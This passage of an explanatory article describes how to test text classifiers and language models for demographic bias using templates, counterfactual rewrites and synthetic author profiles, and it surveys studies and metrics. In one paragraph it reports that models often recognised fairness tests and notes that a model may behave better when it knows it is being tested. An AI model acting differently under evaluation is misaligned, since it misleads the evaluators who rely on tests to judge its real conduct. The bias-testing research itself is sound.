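# Testing Text Classifiers for Demographic Bias with Examples Written by Language Models

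## What these tests measure and why the text is invented

A text classifier assigns a text to a category or gives it a score. Classifiers filter spam, flag abusive comments, rate product reviews as positive or negative, and pick out job applications for a recruiter to read. Some are small models trained for a single task, and others are general language models prompted to answer yes or no. Both kinds can make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and this can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody rereads most of the texts they sort.

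Testers often look for demographic bias by using invented texts. They write examples with known demographic details, keep everything else as similar as possible, and check whether the classifier's decisions change when those details change. People used to write these examples by hand, but language models now write many of them, from one-word edits to whole posts by fictional people with full demographic profiles.

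Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found this problem in content moderation. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* describes a classifier for toxic comments that they trained on 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about one comment in ten was toxic, as in a held-out sample of the same data, more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic, and the model had few harmless uses to learn from.

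In hiring, the text is a CV or a biography. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography, which is close to what a recruiter's search tool has to do. If most of the surgeons in the training data are men, "she" counts as evidence against "surgeon", and a search for surgeons turns up fewer women than it should. Prost and colleagues found that the usual techniques for removing gender from word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model) could make the classifier more biased, because they gave it a clearer signal of gender. A fairly small adjustment to the same techniques reduced the bias.

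How much these biases hurt people depends on what someone does with the classifier's scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a site that removes every comment above some toxicity threshold. If the classifier overrates the toxicity of the word "gay", the subject becomes hard to discuss on that site. On a site where moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, the same flaw gets comments containing the word published sooner. A bias test measures only the classifier, so conclusions about its effect on people need a further argument.

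### Author, subject and target

A text can involve three people or groups: the author who wrote it, the subject it describes and the target it attacks. Each may have a different protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, religion, age or disability on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Group cues in the text indicate these attributes. A cue can be an outright statement ("I am a Muslim"), a name, a dialect or just a topic.

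The harms differ too. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) points out that moderation errors can censor some writers more than others and leave some readers less protected from harassment. Its opening example instead varies the person a post is about. A toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. A site that removes posts scoring above 0.75 would take down the first and leave the second up. These scores don't show how the model would score a post that Rihanna wrote, or a news item about her.

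Test sets often mix the roles. Dixon and colleagues printed a few of their sentence patterns, and the blank names the author's group in "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", the subject's in "___ people are just like everyone else", and the target's in "I hate all ___". They grouped the results by identity word, so a word's rate of false alarms reflects harmless sentences by or about the group, while its rate of missed toxicity comes partly from attacks on the group, which are a separate problem.

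Even a test meant to vary only one role can change another. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) varied only the person a sentence mentions, and explicitly set aside how systems handle text by different groups. But one of its substitutions replaces "my wife" with "my husband", which would also lead many readers to guess a different sex for the speaker.

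### Pairs, labels and two measures

A counterfactual pair is two texts that are meant to differ only in the group they signal and to deserve the same label. The second requirement, called label preservation, is needed because if the correct label changed with the group, a classifier that changed its decision might be right.

Changing the group a text mentions can easily change the label the text deserves. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a language model to remove references to a group from real internet comments. One rewrite turned "Some people are born transgender" into "Some people are born left-handed". Both sentences are harmless, so they deserve the same label. The same swap in an insult may not preserve the label, because a hate-speech rule that covers transgender people need not cover left-handed people. A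 classifier that flagged only the original insult would then be applying the rule correctly. Fryer and colleagues looked only for harmless text that a classifier wrongly flags, and they asked human raters whether each rewrite deserved the original's label.

The simplest measure for these pairs is the flip rate, which Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, defines as the share of original texts for which at least one counterfactual gets a different decision. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label, only that it is the same for the original and its counterfactuals. The flip rate doesn't show whether flips favour or harm a group, so ten flips against women and ten in their favour count the same as twenty against them. Because a single flip is enough for a text to count, a text with thirty variants has more chances to count than a text with two,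 which makes flip rates from different test sets hard to compare.

Two other measures compare groups. The demographic parity difference is the highest rate of favourable decisions in any group minus the lowest. A favourable decision is being shortlisted in hiring, or having a post stay up in moderation. The equalized odds difference also uses the correct labels. It is the larger of two gaps between groups: the gap in the true positive rate (the share of violating posts that the classifier flags) and the gap in the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that it flags).

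Take 100 posts from each of two groups, half of them truly in violation of a site's rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Posts left up | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The demographic parity difference is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The gap in true positive rates is zero and the gap in false positive rates is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so the equalized odds difference is 0.20. The parity difference is half as large because the classifier treats the groups differently only on harmless posts, which are half of the total. If 90 of every 100 posts were harmless and the error rates stayed the same, the parity difference would rise to 0.18 and the equalized odds difference would still be 0.20.

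The parity difference can also be zero when a classifier is biased. Suppose the classifier caught only 35 of group B's 50 violating posts and still flagged 15 harmless ones. It would flag 50 posts from each group, even though it missed more of group B's violating posts and flagged more of its harmless ones. Real data often has the opposite problem, where even a perfect classifier shows a parity difference because one group's posts break the rules more often. Invented text avoids this as long as its labels are right, because the tester can give every group the same mix of violating and harmless posts.

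Published figures with similar names aren't always the same quantity. Dixon and colleagues define equality of odds through false positive and false negative rates, which is equivalent to using false positive and true positive rates, since the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. But they summarise it by adding up each identity term's distance from the overall rate. This sum equals the gap in the table when there are two groups of equal size, but with dozens of terms it grows with the length of the list.

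### From matched job applications to sentence templates

The design is older than text classifiers. Social scientists have sent employers invented applications since at least 1970. In the study that later work relies on most, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They usually sent four résumés per ad, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively African American name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other.

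Applications with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African American names 6.45%. Names were assigned at random, so qualifications can't explain the gap. The demographic parity difference is only 0.032, but it meant that a white applicant needed about ten applications per callback and a black applicant about fifteen. The economists estimated that a white name was worth as much as eight more years of experience. The equalized odds difference can't be computed because nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but random assignment makes the callback rates comparable without those labels.

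The gap also depended on the rest of the résumé. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to nearly 11%, and for African American names from 6.2% to 6.7%. Bertrand and Mullainathan would have reported a gap of a little over two percentage points if they had sent only weak résumés, and about four if they had sent only strong ones.

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names carefully to signal race. They took them from Massachusetts birth certificates of the 1970s, then asked people in public places in Chicago, thirty for each name, what race they would guess. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't associate them with black people, even though black families used them far more than white families did. They preferred names to cues such as membership of a minority organisation because membership might convey more than race. Names can also suggest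 social class, but when they checked the education of mothers who chose each name, they found little sign that class explained the callbacks. They conceded that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with distinctive names don't represent everyone in their group.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers and found that black applicants were contacted 2.1 percentage points less often than white applicants. The gap varied widely between firms, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. An average over employers is therefore a poor guide to any single employer, and there's no reason to expect classifiers to be different.

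A classifier is much easier to test than an employer because the tester can submit the same résumé under two names, or the same sentence under fifty identities, with almost no effort and without raising suspicion. Testers can produce these variations from a template, which is a sentence with a slot in it. Dixon and colleagues filled theirs with a wide range of identity terms to get 77,000 examples, half toxic and half harmless. The template determines each example's label. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which used a similar set, describes the examples as simple sentences that should be clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever term fills the slot.

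Such a set can show whether a repair worked. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words to the training data. On the templates, the chance that a random toxic example outscored a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so extra data alone didn't explain the improvement. On ordinary comments, the repaired model did about as well as the original.

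Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a second well-known set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, for systems that score the emotion in a text. They filled eleven templates, such as "___ feels furious" or "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", with names common among African Americans or European Americans and with paired phrases like "my son" and "my daughter", which gave 8,640 sentences. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the corpus as one of the earliest sets built specifically to detect racial and gender disparities in language systems. Fifty teams in a research competition ran their systems on it without knowing what it was, which produced 219 sets of results.

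At least three quarters of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender, and bias by race was even more common. Most rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and sentences with European American names as more joyful. The average differences were under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though changing a single word could move one system's score by as much as 0.34. Some systems passed the gender test because their errors went in both directions and cancelled out. On the four emotion tasks, the systems with no significant gender difference had larger score gaps within pairs (about 0.04 in each direction) than the systems that failed, and most of them were also poor at scoring real tweets.

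One of the ten African American men's names in the corpus is Jerome, which Bertrand and Mullainathan had rejected because people in Chicago didn't hear it as black. It is hard to say whether this matters for a classifier, since a model learns from how often a name appears in different contexts, not from what people think of it.

Templates miss most of what makes real text long and messy. Kiritchenko and Mohammad noted that they had changed only one word per sentence, and that a longer text with several gendered words might show bigger effects. Lohia objects that swapping one word in a richer sentence produces nonsense, as when "the statue of Christ is magnificent in the church" becomes a sentence about a statue of Vishnu in a church. Fryer and colleagues add that template sentences look little like the text classifiers are used on, and that they leave out indirect references, such as a comment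 about headscarves that doesn't contain the word "Muslim". They also point out that a word list can reveal only the problems its makers had already thought of. I think this last problem is the hardest to fix by writing more templates.

### Why real text is scarce, and what EU law makes of it

To compare a classifier's errors across groups of writers using real posts or CVs instead, the tester has to know which group each writer belongs to. Website comments seldom come with the writer's ethnicity or religion, and Dixon and colleagues say that information about authors and readers is commonly missing. Guessing a writer's group from the text or username amounts to a kind of surveillance, and the guesses would be wrong most often for people who don't write the way others expect of their group.

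Public CVs with demographic labels are also scarce. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, list nine earlier collections. Three include any demographic attribute, and only one of those three is public. So they asked people in Europe to donate CVs along with their age, gender, religion, origin and disability status. After a year they had 1,211 CVs from 1,139 usable submissions, mostly in Spanish, with office and technical jobs overrepresented. Only 84 donors reported a disability. For a group that small, a shortlisting rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so even a true gap of 10 points would be hard to tell from chance. Saldivar and colleagues modelled synthetic CVs on the donated ones.

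In the European Union, the law also affects the choice between real and invented data. Data protection law there generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The ban does not cover some other protected attributes, such as sex and age. The EU's AI Act makes an exception, under conditions, for detecting and correcting bias. Until July 2026 this exception was in Article 10(5) and applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

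Article 4a keeps the condition that a provider may use sensitive data only if it could not find and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The provider must also secure the data, keep it from other parties, delete it afterwards, and record why other data would not have been enough. The article extends the exception, on the same terms, to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, including ordinary moderation tools. It does not require any of these added groups to test for bias. The article already applies, while the Act's main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

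The Act bars testers from using sensitive data until they can explain why invented text, or some other substitute, would not have been effective. Saldivar and colleagues, citing the old article number, read this condition as a recommendation of synthetic data, but the Act doesn't require or recommend it. To meet the condition, a company that wants to ask its users for their religion in order to test a moderation classifier first needs to know how well a classifier's decisions on invented posts predict its decisions on real ones.

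## Changing only the group in an otherwise fixed text

The fewer words differ between two texts, the easier it is to argue that both deserve the same label and that the group caused any change in the classifier's decision. Language models can help keep the difference small in two ways. A tester can have a model write templates longer and more varied than handmade ones, then fill the slots with different groups. Or the tester can have the model remove the mention of a group from a real person's comment.

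### Seventy questions with the person left blank

The best-known slot-filling test comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model's yes-or-no decision about a person depends on that person's age, race and gender. Each question is a paragraph written about someone, such as a loan applicant or a tenant, rather than by them.

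The researchers gave a language model a few kinds of decision, such as whether to grant bail or offer a job, and asked it for more. They fed its answers back and asked again until they had 96 topics. The model then wrote a template for each topic, with placeholders for age, race and gender. Each template had to end in a yes-or-no question where "yes" was the good outcome for the person, and nothing outside the placeholders could hint at the person's group. The details had to favor "yes" but include some reasons against it.

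The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70. They dropped templates about children or students because filling in the ages would have produced contradictions such as a 90-year-old child. They also dropped templates where "yes" wasn't clearly good for the person, such as a question about whether to issue a weather warning. The remaining questions cover mortgages, parole, organ transplants, and going on a date. One is a moderation decision about whether to allow an online comment.

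Nine ages (20 to 100), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five races (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American) combine into 135 demographic profiles, and using each profile in 70 templates gives 9,450 questions. The first version of the questions states the person's age, gender and race. The second states the age but gives a name such as "Jalen Washington", with matching pronouns, from which the model being tested has to infer gender and race. A language model filled in the templates for both versions. For the first, its instructions allowed it to fix minor problems of grammar and flow.

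Claude 2.0 then answered the questions. The researchers ended each prompt just before the final "yes" or "no" and recorded the probability the model gave each word. The model would normally answer "yes" whether that word had a probability of 0.95 or 0.55, so the probabilities show differences that would be missing from the answers alone.

Tamkin and colleagues had people rate whether the questions were well written, sensible and free of formatting errors. The 405 ratings averaged 4.76 out of 5. This is good evidence that the questions read well, but the ratings cover 135 questions from only 29 of the 70 templates. Raters who see one question at a time also can't tell whether the other 134 versions of that question match it.

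*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manual and automated checks found several problems that affect the dataset's validity. Permission to smooth the grammar is itself a risk, because it lets other wording change along with the group. The paper keeps the scenarios but rebuilds the templates under tighter control, which seems wise for anyone using the dataset now.

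### The discrimination score

Tamkin and colleagues converted the probabilities to log-odds before comparing groups. The odds are the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 0.50 chance of "yes" means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A 0.95 chance means odds of 19 and log-odds of about 2.9.

They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of each attribute and also how much that effect varies from question to question:

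y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y is the list of log-odds, one for each question put to the model. X records the person's age, race and gender, and β contains the average effect of each. Z records which template the question came from. u contains each template's baseline and its departures from the average effects, so the effect of being Black can be larger in a visa decision than in a loan decision. ε is the remaining unexplained variation.

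The baseline person is a white man aged 60. Tamkin and colleagues chose white and male because those groups have historically been privileged, and 60 because it is the middle of the age range. An attribute's discrimination score is its coefficient, the amount by which it raises or lowers the log-odds of "yes" relative to the baseline. A positive score indicates discrimination in favour of the group, and a negative score indicates discrimination against it.

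Tamkin and colleagues got very similar results without the regression. Because every person appears in every template, a tester can subtract the baseline's log-odds from the group's in each template and average the differences. Neither calculation, as they ran it, tests for effects specific to a combination of groups. The regression adds the effect of race to the effect of gender, so it would miss a penalty that fell only on Black women.

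A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. If the baseline person has a 0.50 chance of "yes", the favoured person has a 0.73 chance. If the baseline person has a 0.95 chance, the favoured person has a 0.98 chance. The score uses log-odds because, on the plain probability scale, a group could never gain more than 0.05 in the second case, and a strong preference would look weak.

The discrimination score is good at detecting a preference but a poor guide to how many people the preference would affect, because it measures changes in log-odds rather than in decisions. Suppose a system answers "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above 0.50. A score of +1.0 then changes the decision only where the baseline person's probability is between 0.27 and 0.50. The templates are deliberately written to favor "yes", so many of them probably start above that range. A model can therefore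 have a large discrimination score and a demographic parity difference close to zero.

### Stated groups and names

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the baseline when the text stated the group, and it was less favourable to people over 60. The pattern held for most of the questions. It also held when a language model rewrote the questions in other styles, though emotional wording made the effects larger and a formal bulleted list made them smaller.

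Tamkin and colleagues could only guess at the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or the model may have generalized too far from training against racism and sexism. Adding text to the prompt could remove most of the effect. Two of the most successful additions were a warning that discrimination would have legal consequences and a statement that the model could not legally consider protected characteristics. They reduced the average score to about 0.15, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.54, while the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

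The effects of race and gender were much smaller when the model had to infer them from names, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The names may have been too ambiguous to show whether the model discriminates less when the group isn't stated. When Tamkin and colleagues asked people to identify the race each name suggested, people were right for only 58% of the Black names, which included "Jada Williams" and "Naomi Green". For non-binary names such as "Ocean", people identified the gender correctly 39% of the time.

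Names that signal race only weakly make the measured effect smaller. If Claude 2.0 identified race from names as accurately as the raters did, and classified everyone it got wrong as white, the effect for Black people would shrink to 58% of its size even if its treatment of people it identified as Black stayed the same. Asian names are a better test because the raters recognised all of them, and the effect shrank there too. So weak names probably explain only part of the gap, assuming the model identifies race from names roughly as people do.

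Later test-makers have checked their names more carefully. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of invented hiring, lending and medical cases, a panel of ten people and four language models checked the names, and all of them identified the intended race every time. Non-binary gender is still hard to signal with a name. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) notes that, for at least some combinations of race and non-binary gender, no established list of names signals both, and uses unisex names such as Riley and Quinn instead. Most people called Riley are men or women, though, so a test with that name mainly shows how a classifier handles an ambiguous name.

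*Moral Safety in LLMs* also compares three ways of conveying a group in moral dilemmas: a stated label, a name, and a puzzle the model has to solve to identify the group. On most models, replacing the label with a name moved the measured bias in the same direction as replacing it with a puzzle, though by a different amount. This suggests that stating the group has an effect of its own, and that badly chosen names don't fully explain the change.

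Stating the group in the text gives the classifier that information directly, so the test measures only how the group affects its output. If a name signals the group instead, the classifier must first infer it, and a null result could mean either that it didn't infer the group or that the inference didn't change its output. Names are closer to real use, since CVs include names but seldom state the applicant's race or gender. It is better to run both tests when resources allow.

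### What newer models do on these tests

Claude 2.0 is long out of date, but newer models still tend to favor disadvantaged groups when they have to choose between two people. When they judge one person at a time, the effects are often too small to distinguish from noise.

*Compared to What?* (2026) describes a rerun of the 70 stated-group scenarios on two newer models. The researchers also measured how much paraphrasing the questions changed the answers, and they could not distinguish any demographic effect on either model from the effect of paraphrasing. This was true even though the raw scores on the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, looked a lot like Claude 2.0's: +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for people aged 100.

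That result is a weak defence of the models. A test with seventy scenarios has limited power to detect a difference, and a model whose answers vary that much with the wording shouldn't be making decisions about people. Even a small bias against one group would matter, because it wouldn't cancel out over many decisions as random swings tend to.

Letting a model reason before it answers may also affect measured bias, but the evidence conflicts. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), reasoning generally raised the bias scores of three models on the Tamkin questions compared with direct answers. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that a rating difference between Black and white names shrank when they turned reasoning on, but they tested only two models in one domain.

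Their main study is one of the most careful recent tests using names. They wrote 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, put 40 different names on every profile, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2). By comparison, Kline and colleagues found a gap in contacts of 2.1 points among large US employers.

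The text has to stay fixed because differences between texts can look like bias, as happened in the researchers' own tests. When they tested other wordings on a subset of the applications, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in this subset were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

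The researchers also asked the models what the requests were for. When a prompt contained one application under four names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without any hint. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so comparing identical texts side by side is a doubtful way to measure bias. But the models gave the same answer just as often when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they ranked the copies equal in both cases. It's therefore unclear whether the models were being careful about race or treating identical applications identically.

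Noise is also a problem in CV screening. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that adding stated or implied group cues to CVs had no statistically significant effect on the scores or ranks given by GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The cues changed GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, and changed GPT-6.1 Sol's less than rerunning did. The paper warns that instability can hide bias. An erratic model can therefore pass a bias test that a steadier model with the same bias would fail. The paper did find small effects in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, partly because Jev's answers barely vary between runs.

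The tendency to favor disadvantaged groups is easier to see when a model has to choose between candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that most models picked one of two equally qualified candidates in more than 10% of cases, even though they could abstain. When they had to choose, they picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than white ones, although some models, such as GPT-5, were more balanced.

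The order of the candidates can hide the effect of changing the group. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of candidates who were identical except for their stated groups. When the models had to choose, all six favoured the candidate who came first. In the main runs, the candidate from the privileged group always came first, so the models could look biased towards that group. After the researchers reversed the order and averaged the results, the models leaned towards the marginalised candidate.

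The order of answer options can also change a model's choices, so a yes-or-no bias test that uses only one order is hard to trust. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested ordinary language models and "decision models" such as Jev, which companies sell for content moderation and for routing support tickets. Reordering the answers changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices. They also describe two earlier audits of Jev that disagree. One swapped pronouns and found that verdicts shifted with gender. The other found no demographic effect in 150 counterfactual scenarios, because the model tended to choose the first option or "don't know".

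### Taking the group out of a real comment

Fryer and colleagues started from real comments instead of filling templates. They gave LaMDA, a Google chatbot model with 137 billion parameters, a few examples of unrelated rewriting tasks, followed by a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model produced up to 16 attempts at rewriting each comment.

The comments came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million posts from 2015 to 2017 with labels from paid annotators. The selected comments were 10 to 45 words long, and at least 80% of the annotators had marked them as mentioning the group and at most 10% had marked them as toxic. Many toxic comments are toxic only because of a slur, so removing the slur changes the correct label. Starting from harmless comments avoids this problem.

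Software then discarded the worst attempts. It required a score of at least 0.5 on two measures of similarity to the original, one based on shared words (BLEU) and the other on meaning (BERTScore). A small classifier also estimated whether the rewrite still referred to the group. The best remaining attempt went to human raters, who judged it on four criteria:

- whether it was fluent and consistent
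- whether it still referred to the group, openly or indirectly
- whether it deserved the same label as the original
- how close it stayed to the original meaning, from 0 to 4

A rewrite was usable if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label, and scored at least 2 for preserving the original's meaning. A score of 4 meant that the rewrite removed the reference to the group and changed nothing else. A 3 allowed a swap for a similar or neutral word, such as "Christian" for "Muslim", and a 2 allowed a change of topic or small additions.

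Fryer and colleagues compared the language model with three other methods on 200 comments that mention Islam. Deletion removed every word on a list of keywords, and substitution replaced each keyword with a counterpart from Christianity. The third method, Polyjuice, is an earlier general-purpose tool for producing variations of a sentence, built on the small language model GPT-2.

| Method | Fluent | Group removed | Same label | Usable |
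|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Language model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

The percentages for Polyjuice and the language model leave out comments for which they produced no valid rewrite. Across all 200 comments, the language model succeeded on about 60% and Polyjuice on about 9%.

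Deleting the keyword works when it is an adjective the sentence doesn't need. It fails on a comment complaining that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", because it leaves three empty pairs of quotation marks. Polyjuice makes varied changes, but it is hard to control which subject it changes, so most of its rewrites still mentioned Islam.

Plain substitution easily beat the language model here, even though the paper argues for language models. This is partly because most Islamic terms have an obvious Christian counterpart. When Fryer and colleagues tried 20 comments each about Jewish, transgender, and gay, lesbian or bisexual people, substitution succeeded on only 35% to 50%, about the same as the language model. The automatic ranking also hurt the language model's results. When the top-ranked attempt failed, a usable one was often further down the list, and counting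 those would have raised the model's success rate over the four topics to 75%.

The language model could also make several changes that fit together. It turned a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men, which a simple word list could not have done. But it also changed the people's sex, so if a classifier scored the two versions differently, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Substituting words from a list would have produced a worse sentence, but the comparison would have been easier to interpret.

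### Why the swap doesn't work both ways

Fryer and colleagues used the good rewrites to test Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. On average, the toxicity score fell by 0.08 after substitution, by 0.15 after rewriting by the language model and by 0.17 after deletion. All the originals were harmless, so a fall in the score suggests that mentioning Islam had raised it without good reason.

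The small drop for substitution may be the most informative of the three. Substituted comments are still about religion, and Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treated all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic. If so, a tester who only swapped Islam for Christianity would conclude that the classifier had little bias and miss that it scored comments about any faith too high.

However, the three averages come from different sets of comments, because each covers only the usable rewrites (about 66 comments for deletion, 169 for substitution and 119 for the language model). The comments that are still usable after deletion tend to be the easy ones, so some of the difference between methods could come from the comments themselves. An average drop also doesn't show how many comments would cross a site's threshold for removal. These results are for the classifier as it was in 2022.

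Swapping a word for its opposite can also fail to remove the subject. To take transgender people out of a comment, the substitution method changed "transgender" to "cisgender", which means not transgender. But people writing about athletes in general just write "athletes", so anyone who writes "cisgender athletes" is almost certainly discussing transgender athletes too. In the sample of 20 comments, raters judged that only 42% of the substituted versions about transgender people had lost the reference. Similarly, people write "same-sex marriage" but call marriage between a man and a woman just "marriage".

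Removing a group term from a text is a different test from adding one. Changing "transgender athletes" to "athletes" gives a natural sentence on a more general subject, while changing "athletes" to "cisgender athletes" introduces a controversy. Slot-filling can also add details that a text would normally leave out. Tamkin's baseline person is explicitly white and male, which an ordinary loan file would rarely mention, so both the group and the oddity of stating it may affect a model's output. A version that leaves out race and gender would help separate these effects.

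Fryer and colleagues removed mentions of groups but never asked the language model to insert one, because they didn't want it to write demeaning text about minorities. This was a sensible precaution, but it limits the test to whether mentioning a group raises the classifier's score. The method wasn't meant to compare how a classifier treats the same comment about different groups.

### Editing call transcripts

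Companies now apply this kind of editing to much longer texts. Call centres use language models to read call transcripts and grade the employee (the "agent") on questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" The grades can affect pay and promotion. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work for Observe.AI, a company in this business, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts.

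Some edits changed the agent's name and pronouns, and others inserted short phrases that suggest a group, such as "Inshallah" or a few words of Spanish. Another language model checked that each edited transcript kept its meaning. Unlike the loan questions, these transcripts test how a classifier treats people's own words, because the agent speaks half of the conversation.

Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of pairs of versions got different yes-or-no grades. Unlike Lohia's flip rate, this one doesn't grow with the number of versions. The figures are averages over 13 kinds of change, only four of which concern a protected attribute (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability). The others include politeness, job title and the time of the call. Showing the model the agent's past performance produced the highest flip rates, up to 16.4%. If the earlier grades were biased, this effect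 would carry that bias into the new ones, though it isn't discrimination in itself.

Changing only a name that signals ethnicity flipped about 6% of grades on average, and changing the name and adding phrases flipped nearly 10%. Ordinary randomness affects both figures, so it can't easily explain the difference. The added words might explain it, because extra words can change a model's answer whether or not they signal a group. A good control would be to add a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "take care" instead of "God bless", and count the flips.

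Some edits change more than they should. One gender example replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which also changes the apparent ethnicity. The flip rate can't show whether agents called Priya get worse grades or just different ones. Telling the models to be fair improved consistency only modestly, whereas similar instructions had removed most of the effect in Claude 2.0.

### Text that never names a group

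All of these methods need text with a reference to the group that can be changed. A template has its slots, a transcript has the agent's name, and Fryer and colleagues used only comments that clearly mentioned a group. But much of what people post, such as a Muslim user's complaint about bus fares, may contain no such reference for a tester to delete or replace.

A classifier can still treat that user's posts differently because of dialect, slang or the subjects that come up. Changing the username would test only part of this, and many moderation systems never see a username. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results for names may not hold when dialect conveys race. The phrases inserted into call transcripts test a little more, but someone who grew up speaking Spanish at home doesn't simply speak standard English with a few Spanish words added. To test a classifier on that kind of writing,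 the generator has to write the whole text as that person might, but then the two texts being compared will differ in much more than the group.

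## Writing posts from a whole demographic profile

In *Beyond Dataset Creation*, Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) had a language model write whole posts as fictional people, to test classifiers that look for radical content online. Their dataset, COUNTER, contains about 7,800 real posts in English, French and Arabic from sites such as Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, Telegram and 4chan, mostly on far-right or jihadist themes. The main label, "call for action", grades how strongly a post urges its readers to act, on five levels from none to very high. Another grades how radical it is, on six levels.

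The researchers wanted to know whether their classifiers made more mistakes on posts by some groups of people than by others. They couldn't test this on the real posts because they knew almost nothing about who wrote them. Many people on these sites use pseudonyms, and many platforms restrict access to account data. Even the author's location was missing for about 90% of the English and Arabic posts and for all of the French ones. So the researchers invented authors and had a language model write a separate test set in English and French.

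### Building the fictional authors

Each profile describes one account holder and can include an account name, a short self-description like a Twitter bio, place of residence, one or two nationalities, gender, ethnicity, religion, political view, age, job, household income, interests, and a style of language from vulgar to very formal. Riabi and colleagues tried to cover as many protected attributes as possible because most studies look only at gender and race. They based some profiles on real ones in the dataset.

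They wrote base profiles and then made variations by changing a few variables and keeping the rest. Unlike the texts in a counterfactual pair, the posts from two of these profiles can differ in more than the changed variables, because the generator writes new posts for each profile. Two fictional people who differ only in religion may post about different subjects in different tones. Some of that variation would appear even if the tester ran the same profile twice, so the tester would need several runs of each profile to measure the effect of changing the religion.

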